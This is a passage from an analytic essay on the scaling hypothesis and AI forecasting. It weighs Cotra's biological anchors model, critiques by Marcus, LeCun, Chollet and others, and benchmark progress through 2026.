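None of these results mentions human-level AI. Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* supplied the connection, in an argument that he called the pretraining thesis. It measures error in bits per character, a unit like the loss but counted by letter. A model guessing at random needs 8 bits for each character. The argument has six steps:

1. **Text records thought.** People rely on logic, causes and facts about the world when they write, so their writing contains traces of all of these.
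2. **A model learns the easy patterns first.** Letter frequencies bring the error down to about 5 bits, and vocabulary and punctuation bring it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense.
3. **The errors that remain need understanding.** A model that has ice "melt" in a freezer, or forgets that a character has died, is making mistakes that no knowledge of spelling can fix.
4. **Scale keeps lowering the average error.** Kaplan's curves show this, and GPT-3 stayed on them.
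5. **As the average falls, the model learns to understand.** Understanding is eventually the simplest way to remove the errors that remain.
6. **At the human level of error, the model matches people.** Branwen puts this level at about 0.7 bits. A model that predicted every text as well as a person could replace people in any writing job.

Scaling laws are evidence for step 4, but they don't establish step 5. They predict a model's average error over all the text, and that average can fall because the model has learned to reason or because it has memorised more names and dates.

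Branwen offers a mechanism for step 5. He pictures a large network as containing many smaller models that compete to explain the data. At first, a model that memorises sums is simpler than one that can add. But the training text contains so many sums that the memorising model would have to grow enormous, and eventually the simplest model that predicts them all is one that does arithmetic. If this account is right, we would expect a jump in arithmetic like GPT-3's. But arithmetic is a single, simple skill with clear rules. The account does not show how much text a network needs before it learns to plan a project or judge a legal argument, or whether enough such text exists.

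Important errors can also have little effect on the average loss. Any reader would notice a wrong "he" or "she", but choosing correctly improves the average by less than 0.02 bits. Branwen takes this to mean that the last small gains are the most valuable. Brown and colleagues listed the same fact as a weakness, since training counts every token equally, however important it is. Both can be right. If reasoning barely affects the average, a tiny fall in loss might bring a large gain in reasoning, but the loss could also keep falling for a long time without that gain.

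Kaplan and colleagues had left the question open. They compared the smooth fall in loss to the smooth growth of an economy, where nobody could tell from the growth alone which inventions had produced it. Branwen called the thesis "logically impeccable" but said it hadn't convinced him before GPT-3 because it felt like a magic trick. He said he didn't know what still larger models would learn and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

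In his one attempt to put numbers on the question, he mistakenly wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits and the second is in natural-logarithm units. GPT-2's loss in natural-logarithm units was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. This arguably helps his case, because the new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than he thought.

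Step 6 also has a problem. Estimates of human performance depend on experiments in which people guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon's, from 1951, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.67 for Chinchilla on ordinary web pages and 0.48 on legal opinions. (They measured bits per byte, which is nearly the same in English.) Both figures are below Branwen's 0.7, yet Chinchilla was far from human level, scoring 67.6% on exam questions where experts scored about 90%. The comparison is rough, since the human experiments used different text and Chinchilla may have seen some of the test passages in training. Even so, a loss of 0.7 did not mark human-level performance, as the argument required.

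### Who thought scale was enough

Branwen believed that OpenAI was betting on the strong form of the hypothesis, and he said that two of its leading researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, believed it. He quotes Sutskever in 2019: "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Sutskever was enthusiastic, but he did not say there that nothing else was needed. Both men also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which treated scale as the main driver of progress but warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add a different approach, such as learning goals from people, reinforcement learning or training on images.

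The boldest statement came from DeepMind, to which Branwen had attributed the weak form. In May 2022 it released Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. The Next Web, a technology news site, published a sceptical opinion piece, and on 14 May Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

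The rest of his post is less extreme. It lists the remaining work, including making models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, and giving them smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic, took him to mean that AGI could come from larger scale without any fundamental innovation, a view that Marcus named "scaling-über-alles" and others came to call scaling maximalism. That is a reasonable reading of "The Game is Over". But nobody in 2022 knew how to give a model a much smarter memory, and the claim would be wrong if that required a new discovery.

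Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was more cautious. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described ever more accurate predictive models as a "necessary, but probably insufficient" part of an AGI system. He thought large models lacked the kind of planning and search used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and DeepMind was working on adding them. He and de Freitas agreed that models should get bigger, but they seem to have differed over whether the missing abilities would take new ideas or only more engineering.

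## 2020 to 2022: turning computing power into a date

Scaling laws show how a network's errors fall as compute grows, but not how much compute human-level AI would take. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate that amount. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, compares the compute needed to train a sufficiently powerful system with the compute a developer could afford, and estimates the year when the second will reach the first. Her median estimate, which did not rely on a survey, was near 2050.

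Moravec and Kurzweil had used an earlier version of this method to estimate when a computer could match the brain's operations per second. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train such a system, which takes far more compute. She posted the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that its estimates were "very much in flux". Even so, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) wrote in *Biological Anchors* that he expected it to affect millions of dollars in funding.

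The "TAI" in the title stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI with an impact on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this as the world economy growing ten times faster, so that it doubles in 2.5 years instead of 25. Her report considers one way to get there, by training a single large model and running many copies of it. She pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Such a model would be close to human-level AI, but her definition also requires the economy to change quickly once the model exists.

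### Six comparisons with biology

Nobody knew how much compute such a model would need, so Cotra used six estimates, called "anchors". Two of them count operations that brains have already performed. The lifetime anchor covers one human brain from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor covers all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out her figures.

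The other four start from the brain's processing speed and use scaling laws to estimate how much training data a model of that power would need. The compute needed for training then depends on how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a small change to it has helped, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. This is about a second of reading for a model that predicts the next word, but could be months for one that learns to run research projects. She considered it the largest source of uncertainty and used three ranges, each requiring about 300 times as much compute as the one before.

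| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Crossing year, by the simple method below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2037 |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, long horizon | 10³³ | 10% | 2040 |
| Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2054 |
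| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2070 |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because it implied that AI systems that already existed had a substantial chance of being transformative. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

### Where the curves cross

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote a summary also called *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). He estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the longest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than the world's total wealth.

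Cotra projected three trends that would close the gap. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy's output.

The middle horizon has the largest weight, so it makes a good example:

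1. **Affordable compute.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, by Cotra's estimate. Two halvings of the price make that 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶.
2. **Required compute.** The anchor gives 3 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms halve this every 2.5 years, it is 7.5 × 10³³ in 2025.
3. **The gap.** The requirement is about 19 million times what a developer can afford, or 24.2 doublings.
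4. **Speed of closing.** Prices and algorithms each contribute 0.4 doublings a year, and spending contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.3.
5. **The crossing.** At that rate, 24.2 doublings take 18.6 years. Spending reaches its ceiling in about 2042, which slows the last stretch slightly, so the curves cross in 2044.

The highest requirement in the table is ten trillion times the lowest, but the dates differ by only 43 years, because steady doubling covers even enormous gaps fairly quickly.

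Cotra's full model spreads each anchor over a wide range, limits how far algorithms can improve, and weights the results before combining them. It gave an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and she rounded this median to 2050.

### How much of the scaling hypothesis the model needs

The model relies on only part of the scaling hypothesis. It assumes that 2020 methods would produce transformative AI with enough compute and data, and that the amount needed is not astronomically large. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the chance of this at 80%. The model does not assume that predicting text is sufficient, since it puts most of its weight on anchors with much longer horizons. It also assumes that algorithms will improve.

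The forecast uses scaling laws only to estimate how much data a brain-sized network would need. They don't show that such a network could do a scientist's work, so that assumption rests on the comparison with the brain. Karnofsky also acknowledged that developers might have the estimated compute and still not build transformative AI, because they lack a practical way to give a model a huge number of attempts at a months-long project.

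A later model from Epoch AI relies more heavily on scaling laws, using them to estimate the required compute directly, without biological anchors. With Epoch's default inputs, its median date is 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*.

### The 2022 update

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised her estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The year by which she gave it a 10% chance moved from about 2032 to about 2026.

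The most important change was that Cotra moved the target from automating science in general to automating most of AI research, which she thought would speed up progress enough for the rest to follow soon afterwards. This made short horizons more plausible, because programming and machine-learning experiments give quick feedback and an AI that does them would not have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. She also gave explicit weight to a brain-sized language model with a horizon of about one second.

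Some of her other changes were to the inputs:

- **Hardware.** She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Newer chips were about 2.5 times better than the one she had used, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price, and developers kept their chips busier.
- **Investment.** Profitable AI products would attract more money for research, so hardware and algorithms might improve faster than past trends suggested.

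Under the simple method, the choice of target changes the date more than the hardware correction does. Going from the middle horizon to the short one moves the crossing from 2044 to 2037, and a one-second horizon moves it to about 2033. The tenfold hardware correction moves it by only two and a half years.

The Chinchilla result, by contrast, suggested a later date. Cotra had based the model's size on a comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data than she had assumed. A reader commenting on the update objected that a more efficient way of training good models should not make AI arrive later. The objection is fair, because if a smaller model can do a larger one's work, human-level AI may not need a model as large as the brain comparison suggests.

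### Yudkowsky's criticism and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that forecasting the date from computing power was unsound. In his view, the date depends on how fast compute grows, how fast knowledge of AI grows, and how much compute a developer with a given amount of knowledge would need. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third.

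Yudkowsky compared the anchors to an argument from electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently. The analogy is only partly convincing, because scaling laws connect compute with performance among neural networks, and no similar law exists for watts. But scaling laws don't connect neural networks with brains, which is the step Yudkowsky disputed.

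He also said that such estimates would usually be too high, because they are based on the best method known today and researchers keep looking for methods that need less computing power. He cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. A 2020 report with a median of 2050 fitted the rule exactly, and he suspected that adjustable inputs such as algorithmic progress had made the match possible.

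Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. He had argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model gives a rough upper limit, because by the time anyone can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. He added that past forecasts fit Platt's law only loosely, and that people had drawn very different medians from Cotra's report. His own was forty years away, while others' were fifteen years or less.

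Karnofsky's defence answers the complaint that the report ignored better methods, but only if the brute-force route would succeed. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and expected a scaled-up GPT to level off not far above GPT-3. By 2026 models had gone far beyond that, although developers had also added other kinds of training. The defence also makes 2050 an odd median, because if 2050 is an upper limit, the best guess should be earlier. Cotra had kept 2050 as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as data, testing and regulation, could cause delays even after the compute became affordable.

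Yudkowsky had expected AI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better. In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judged that deep learning was succeeding quickly and that no new paradigm had appeared.

### The inputs against the record to 2026

Cotra's report correctly predicted that AI would keep improving as developers spent far more on compute. Its inputs also implied a reasonable figure for a 2025 training run, 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶. The figure was close partly by luck, because Cotra had underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy and probably overestimated spending on a single run, and these errors offset each other.

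| Input | Cotra's 2020 assumption | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | Halves every 2.5 years | Roughly held |
| Spending | Doubles every two years after 2025 | Growth roughly held at first, but company budgets have since grown faster |
| Algorithms | Become about 1.3 times as efficient each year | About 3 times |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Grew, adding to compute |
| AI speeding up AI research | Left out | Little effect by early 2026, according to Alexander |

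Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute budget was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Cotra's assumption about spending amounts to 1.4-fold growth a year. The comparison is loose because company budgets pay for experiments and serving customers as well as training.

Cotra's largest error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot optimise for it as directly as for a narrow test. But progress has been faster at the frontier, where there was more left to improve. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that better techniques and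 data cut the cost of developing models by about two-thirds each year.

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year from 2020 and the other assumptions stay the same, the hand calculation gives 2032 instead of 2044. Alexander reports that John Crox got a similar date, 2030, by putting Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model.

These corrected dates still depend on the anchors. Under the same correction, developers had passed the lifetime anchor by 2025, but the world economy did not start growing ten times faster, so that anchor was evidently too low. Nobody yet knows whether the others are also too low.

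The most important omission from Cotra's model is AI that speeds up its own development. Her curves follow fixed trends, but AI that improves algorithms or chips would bring the next improvement sooner. Davidson's revision added this effect, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander found that the effect had barely begun by February 2026, so it cannot explain why progress had outpaced the model until then. It is, however, a reason to expect larger errors later.

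### Why agreement with the surveys proved little

Cotra's median, near 2050, matched the expert surveys' date for HLMI, and she had reached it by a different method. The match supports the surveys less than it seemed to, because she was forecasting an economic transformation, while the survey respondents were forecasting what machines could do. The survey date also depended heavily on the wording of the question, and the date for FAOL was much later.

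Her own date was almost as flexible. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, forecast several of her inputs. They expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that these and their other answers moved the model's median to about 2090, though it still gave about a 3% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030. Some of their forecasts soon proved too cautious. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had already spent more than that on a single run by 2023.

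With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance, using a definition based on 15% annual growth. Since the two methods can differ ninefold even when the same people supply the answers, their agreement on 2050 in another case could easily be a coincidence.

Cotra's judgements were also not fully independent of conventional opinion. Karnofsky said that he and Cotra both tended to push dates later because a claim of imminent upheaval carries a burden of proof. Researchers answering surveys may do the same, in which case their forecasts and Cotra's would share an error.

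## 2022 to 2026: the case against scale and the replies

Critics of the scaling hypothesis said that larger networks would predict text better without learning to reason, plan or handle new situations as people do. Between 2022 and 2026, models did many things that critics had said they could not. But by then, as well as using larger networks and more text, developers were rewarding models for correct answers and letting them compute for longer before answering. Both sides could therefore claim to have been right.

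Most of the critics' predictions about particular tasks have failed. Their objections about how much data neural networks need, and about work that no program can grade, have held up better.

### Reasoning, world models and novelty

In March 2022 Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He argued that scaling laws measure the wrong thing, because a network can predict words better without understanding them better. He also pointed out that the laws are observed regularities that may stop holding. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed him.

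Later in 2022 Marcus suggested that scale might not make models better at understanding implied answers. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer is "I wore gloves", a listener understands "no". The best model got 80.6% of such questions right, and for most models size made little difference. He wrote that getting stuck near 80% on even one important task like this might be "game over" for scaling. The test's designers later found that GPT-4 matched the average person on it when told to reason step by step.

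LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had his own doubts about language models. He thought text left out most of what people know about the physical world. In early 2022 he gave the example of an object resting on a table. Everyone knows that pushing the table moves the object too, but he believed that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

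He also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, and the model can't fix errors, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for one of 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models can't fix their errors is false. By 2026 they were completing tasks that took far more than 10,000 tokens.

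The AI researcher François Chollet objected to how people measured progress, because a model can do well on a test by memorising similar questions. He instead defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. In each of his 2019 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 solved none, and after four more years of scaling GPT-4o solved about 5%. This was good evidence that more text and parameters alone did little to help models solve unfamiliar problems.

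### Arguments from learning theory

In early 2023 the machine-learning researcher Joar Skalse collected ten arguments in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*. Some of them concern the step from better prediction to general intelligence, a step that is part of Branwen's pretraining thesis.

Chinchilla's results had already suggested that predicting text as well as a person does is not enough to reach human level. Skalse pointed out that even GPT-1, released in 2018, predicted the next word better than people do but was far below human level at answering questions.

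Steady improvement with scale does not prove that scale is enough either. Skalse imagined a program that stores all its training text in a table and, given some words, outputs whichever word most often came next. With enough text, this program would also predict as well as possible. But 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could ever fill the table. The case for scale therefore also depends on language models reaching the required level with an amount of text and compute that someone can obtain.

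Skalse also argued that networks may memorise where a person would understand. Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers, and all its examples are odd. Every odd number in binary ends in 1, so the network can get a perfect score by always writing 1 at the end, but it will then fail on every even number. Skalse suspected that language models did something similar, because GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not solve a small maze described in words.

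He also adapted an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. Fodor concluded that thoughts are made of parts that combine by rules, as sentences are. Neural networks do not have this structure built in, so they might reach a limit that making them larger would not remove.

A reader replied that most of these arguments would also show that people are not intelligent, since brains are networks too, and that a language model can carry out a program by writing down each step. Skalse answered that brains may have useful structure from birth, and that a network able to represent rules might still not learn them from data. That was a fair answer in 2023, but by 2026 models were working out the rules of unfamiliar games and writing them down. The maze example has failed, and so has any version of Fodor's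 argument under which networks cannot learn to use rules.

Skalse did not think any of his ten arguments strongly refuted the scaling view, and he gave substantial probability to both early and late dates. The argument that has held up best is that a language model's parameters are fixed after training, and that training it on new material tends to erase what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers have mostly worked around this by giving models notes to read.

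### Running out of data, chips and power

*Will scaling work?*, by the podcast host Patel (2023), presents the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic roughly estimates that a model would need 10³⁵ operations of training to write a scientific paper as well as a person can. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, this becomes about 0.3D², so 10³⁵ operations require roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. The Skeptic says this is 100,000 times as much text as developers have.

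The size of the gap depends on which text counts. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Using that figure would reduce the shortfall to about 2,000-fold. Reusing text and adding images would narrow the gap a little but could not close it.

The Believer replies that models can produce their own training data. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, developers can reward the successes until it succeeds ten times in a hundred, then ninety, and then move on to harder problems. The model only has to be better at judging an answer than at producing one. The Skeptic objects that nobody has shown this increases a model's underlying ability, and that a better network design would have to bring a bigger improvement than the previous twenty years of research did. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better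 hardware would together produce AGI by 2040. He thought the sceptics would be right if self-generated data did not work.

The Believer was right about this. The estimate of 10³⁵ operations, which assumed that a model learns only by imitating text, was also much too high. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with about 946 megawatts for its computers. If its chips performed a trillion useful operations per joule, which is generous, it could do about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. Training with 10³⁵ operations would take more than three million such centres a full year, yet models trained with far less computation were already producing original mathematics.

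Marcus had made a similar argument about power in 2022. He cited a manuscript he was contributing to on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The manuscript estimated that reaching the required performance by scaling would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used that year. That is about 120 times what Colossus 2 would use in a year at full power. This forecast failed too, as leading models were close to perfect on many of BIG-bench's hardest tasks by early 2025.

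Physical limits can still delay human-level AI. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. A thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years at the new rate, compared with just under four at the old one. Developers can use a larger share of their chips for one training run, but eventually the computing power used for training can grow no faster than the total supply. Epoch AI also found that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and expected that growth to slow. The objection about inputs is therefore still a reason to doubt forecasts that assume the growth of the early 2020s will continue for another decade.

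### Whether abilities appear without warning

If models can gain abilities suddenly as they grow, nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive from a smooth curve of falling error. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described many such "emergent" abilities, which only the larger models had. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) summarises the dispute.

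Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others. Its accuracy per digit may improve gradually while its score for complete answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
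| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in GPT models' arithmetic performance disappeared. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image tasks by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

This may not explain every jump. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% with a thirteenfold increase in size. If each answer had three independent digits, accuracy per digit would have risen from under 46% to 93%, which is smoother but still a large gain.

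Schaeffer's explanation is useful to a forecaster who knows which partial score to track, such as the number of correct digits in a sum, but there is no agreed partial score for writing a legal brief or running an experiment. Users also need the whole answer to be correct. If a job has 100 steps and every step must succeed, the chance of success is 5% when each step is 97% reliable, 37% at 99%, and 90% at 99.9%. A small gain in reliability could therefore make a model useful for a whole occupation soon after it had seemed hopeless, and a government watching only for completed jobs would get little warning.

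### Whether anyone can test the claim

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is the scaling law, which anyone could refute by showing that the error had stopped falling. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that nobody can refute the strong version because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model fails to gain some ability, a supporter can always say that the next model will gain it.

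Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that researchers lack good measures of machine ability. Commentators had put GPT-4's IQ at about 150 and Claude 3's at about 100. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists think the tests measure a common ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that language models show no comparable pattern, so the IQ figures mean very little. They recommend that researchers publish predictions before training a model and score the model in several ways.

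Their criticism of the strong version is correct, but supporters can fix the problem by naming an ability and a date. Critics who say something is missing should do the same. Marcus did this in late 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would manage ten difficult tasks. According to Patel, OpenAI also accurately forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. That supports only the weak version, because predicting a model's error is much easier than predicting what it will be able to do.

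### Doubts about larger training runs

By late 2024 some people in the industry were expressing doubts like Marcus's. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called scaling laws empirical observations, not physical laws. In February 2025 Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Marcus found that it invented an earthquake and could not label the parts of a bicycle.

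Disappointment with a single model is weak evidence that the scaling laws had stopped holding. Under the Chinchilla formula, 15 times the compute removes only about a third of the avoidable error, so the model should be expected to still make foolish mistakes. The disappointing result does show how much more compute further progress would take if developers had no other method.

A survey published in March 2025 found that many researchers shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked its community about the future of the field, and 475 people responded. AAAI (2025) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

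The 76% figure is less clear than it looks. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with bodies, so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller group that chose AGI. Two-thirds of the 475 respondents were mainly academics, and about a fifth were students. The question's wording also gives no date and doesn't specify how much a method can change before it stops being "current". News reports narrowed the claim. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentioned only language models, and TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models.

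Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The report, written by 24 researchers, lists continual learning, long-term planning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world as weaknesses. But its chapter on AI with bodies says there seems to be no intrinsic obstacle to human-level performance.

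Ilya Sutskever's doubts carried particular weight because he had been one of the best-known believers in scale. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and the field was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He did not believe a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he said that models generalise much worse than people. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but something important would still be missing. His position is close to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind in 2020.

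### Rewarding correct answers and computing for longer

By the time of Sutskever's interview, developers had two other ways to use compute. One was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers:

1. **Start with a language model.** Training on text has already taught it a good deal of mathematics and programming.
2. **Set a problem that a program can mark.** This might be a sum with a known answer or a piece of software with tests.
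3. **Collect many attempts.** The model writes out its reasoning each time, and most attempts may fail.
4. **Reinforce what worked.** An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the reasoning in successful attempts more likely.
5. **Repeat with harder problems.** The model now succeeds often enough on these to learn from them.

The other was to use more compute when answering. A model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning, check its work and start again, or it can make many attempts and choose the best. If it solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of success and 500 attempts give it 99%. Most of that benefit disappears without a way to check which attempts are correct.

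OpenAI's o1 combined the two methods in September 2024. Its successor, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 that December, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute to answer. OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in its training, but no earlier language model had come close to either score.

Some evidence suggested that reinforcement learning only made existing abilities more reliable, as Patel's Skeptic had said. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared several models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with hundreds of attempts per problem the original models solved at least as many problems. The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less for very hard problems. If the original model would need a trillion attempts to find a proof, it has that ability only in theory, and training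 that makes the proof likely adds something useful.

Marcus made a better objection in 2025. He noticed that developers mainly demonstrated these methods in mathematics and programming, where they can generate unlimited problems with verified answers. He doubted that the gains would extend to open-ended work, where software can't check the answers.

### Whether the gains confirm the scaling hypothesis

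Whether the gains support the case for scale depends on what a person believed beforehand. They give little support to the view that predicting more text with larger networks would be enough, because different methods raised the scores. Nobody knows what text prediction alone would eventually have achieved, since developers stopped relying on it. Marcus was right that pure scaling had not produced AGI by 2025.

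The view that known methods and incremental improvements would be enough has much more support. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and OpenAI's GPT-3 researchers had named it in 2020 as a likely addition. Both new methods also improve as developers spend more compute on them, and Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" came from search and learning. Patel's debate is especially useful because he wrote it before the result was known. His Skeptic said there was no evidence that reinforcement learning could make up for the shortage of text, but such evidence soon appeared.

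It took over four years to get from GPT-3 to o1, and money alone did not shorten that time. If human-level AI needs two more steps of similar difficulty, a forecast based only on compute might be several years too early. Progress could continue while researchers looked for those steps.

The best entries in the 2026 ARC Prize contest also depended on many ideas. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that compressed an openly available 176-billion-parameter model to run on modest hardware, had several agents write and test programs, and used some reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the system's success. This is evidence against the claim that scale alone is enough, though the system relied on a language model that someone else had trained at great expense.

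### The sceptics' own tests

The hardest tests for the scaling view are the ones sceptics designed to expose what models lacked. Scores on several of them rose very quickly.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 99.9%, September 2026 | 100%, November 2026 |
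| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of grid puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues introduced it, they reported that o3 scored 3%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 95.8%. Much smaller systems improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the contest's winner, who had to work offline with limited hardware, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. A network of only 76 million parameters reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

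In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on a public set of puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's best neural system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This result supports the sceptics' view that explicit rules are useful, although the highest scores came from systems built around large language models. It also means that a program designed for such puzzles can score well on ARC-AGI-2, so a good score is weak evidence of general ability.

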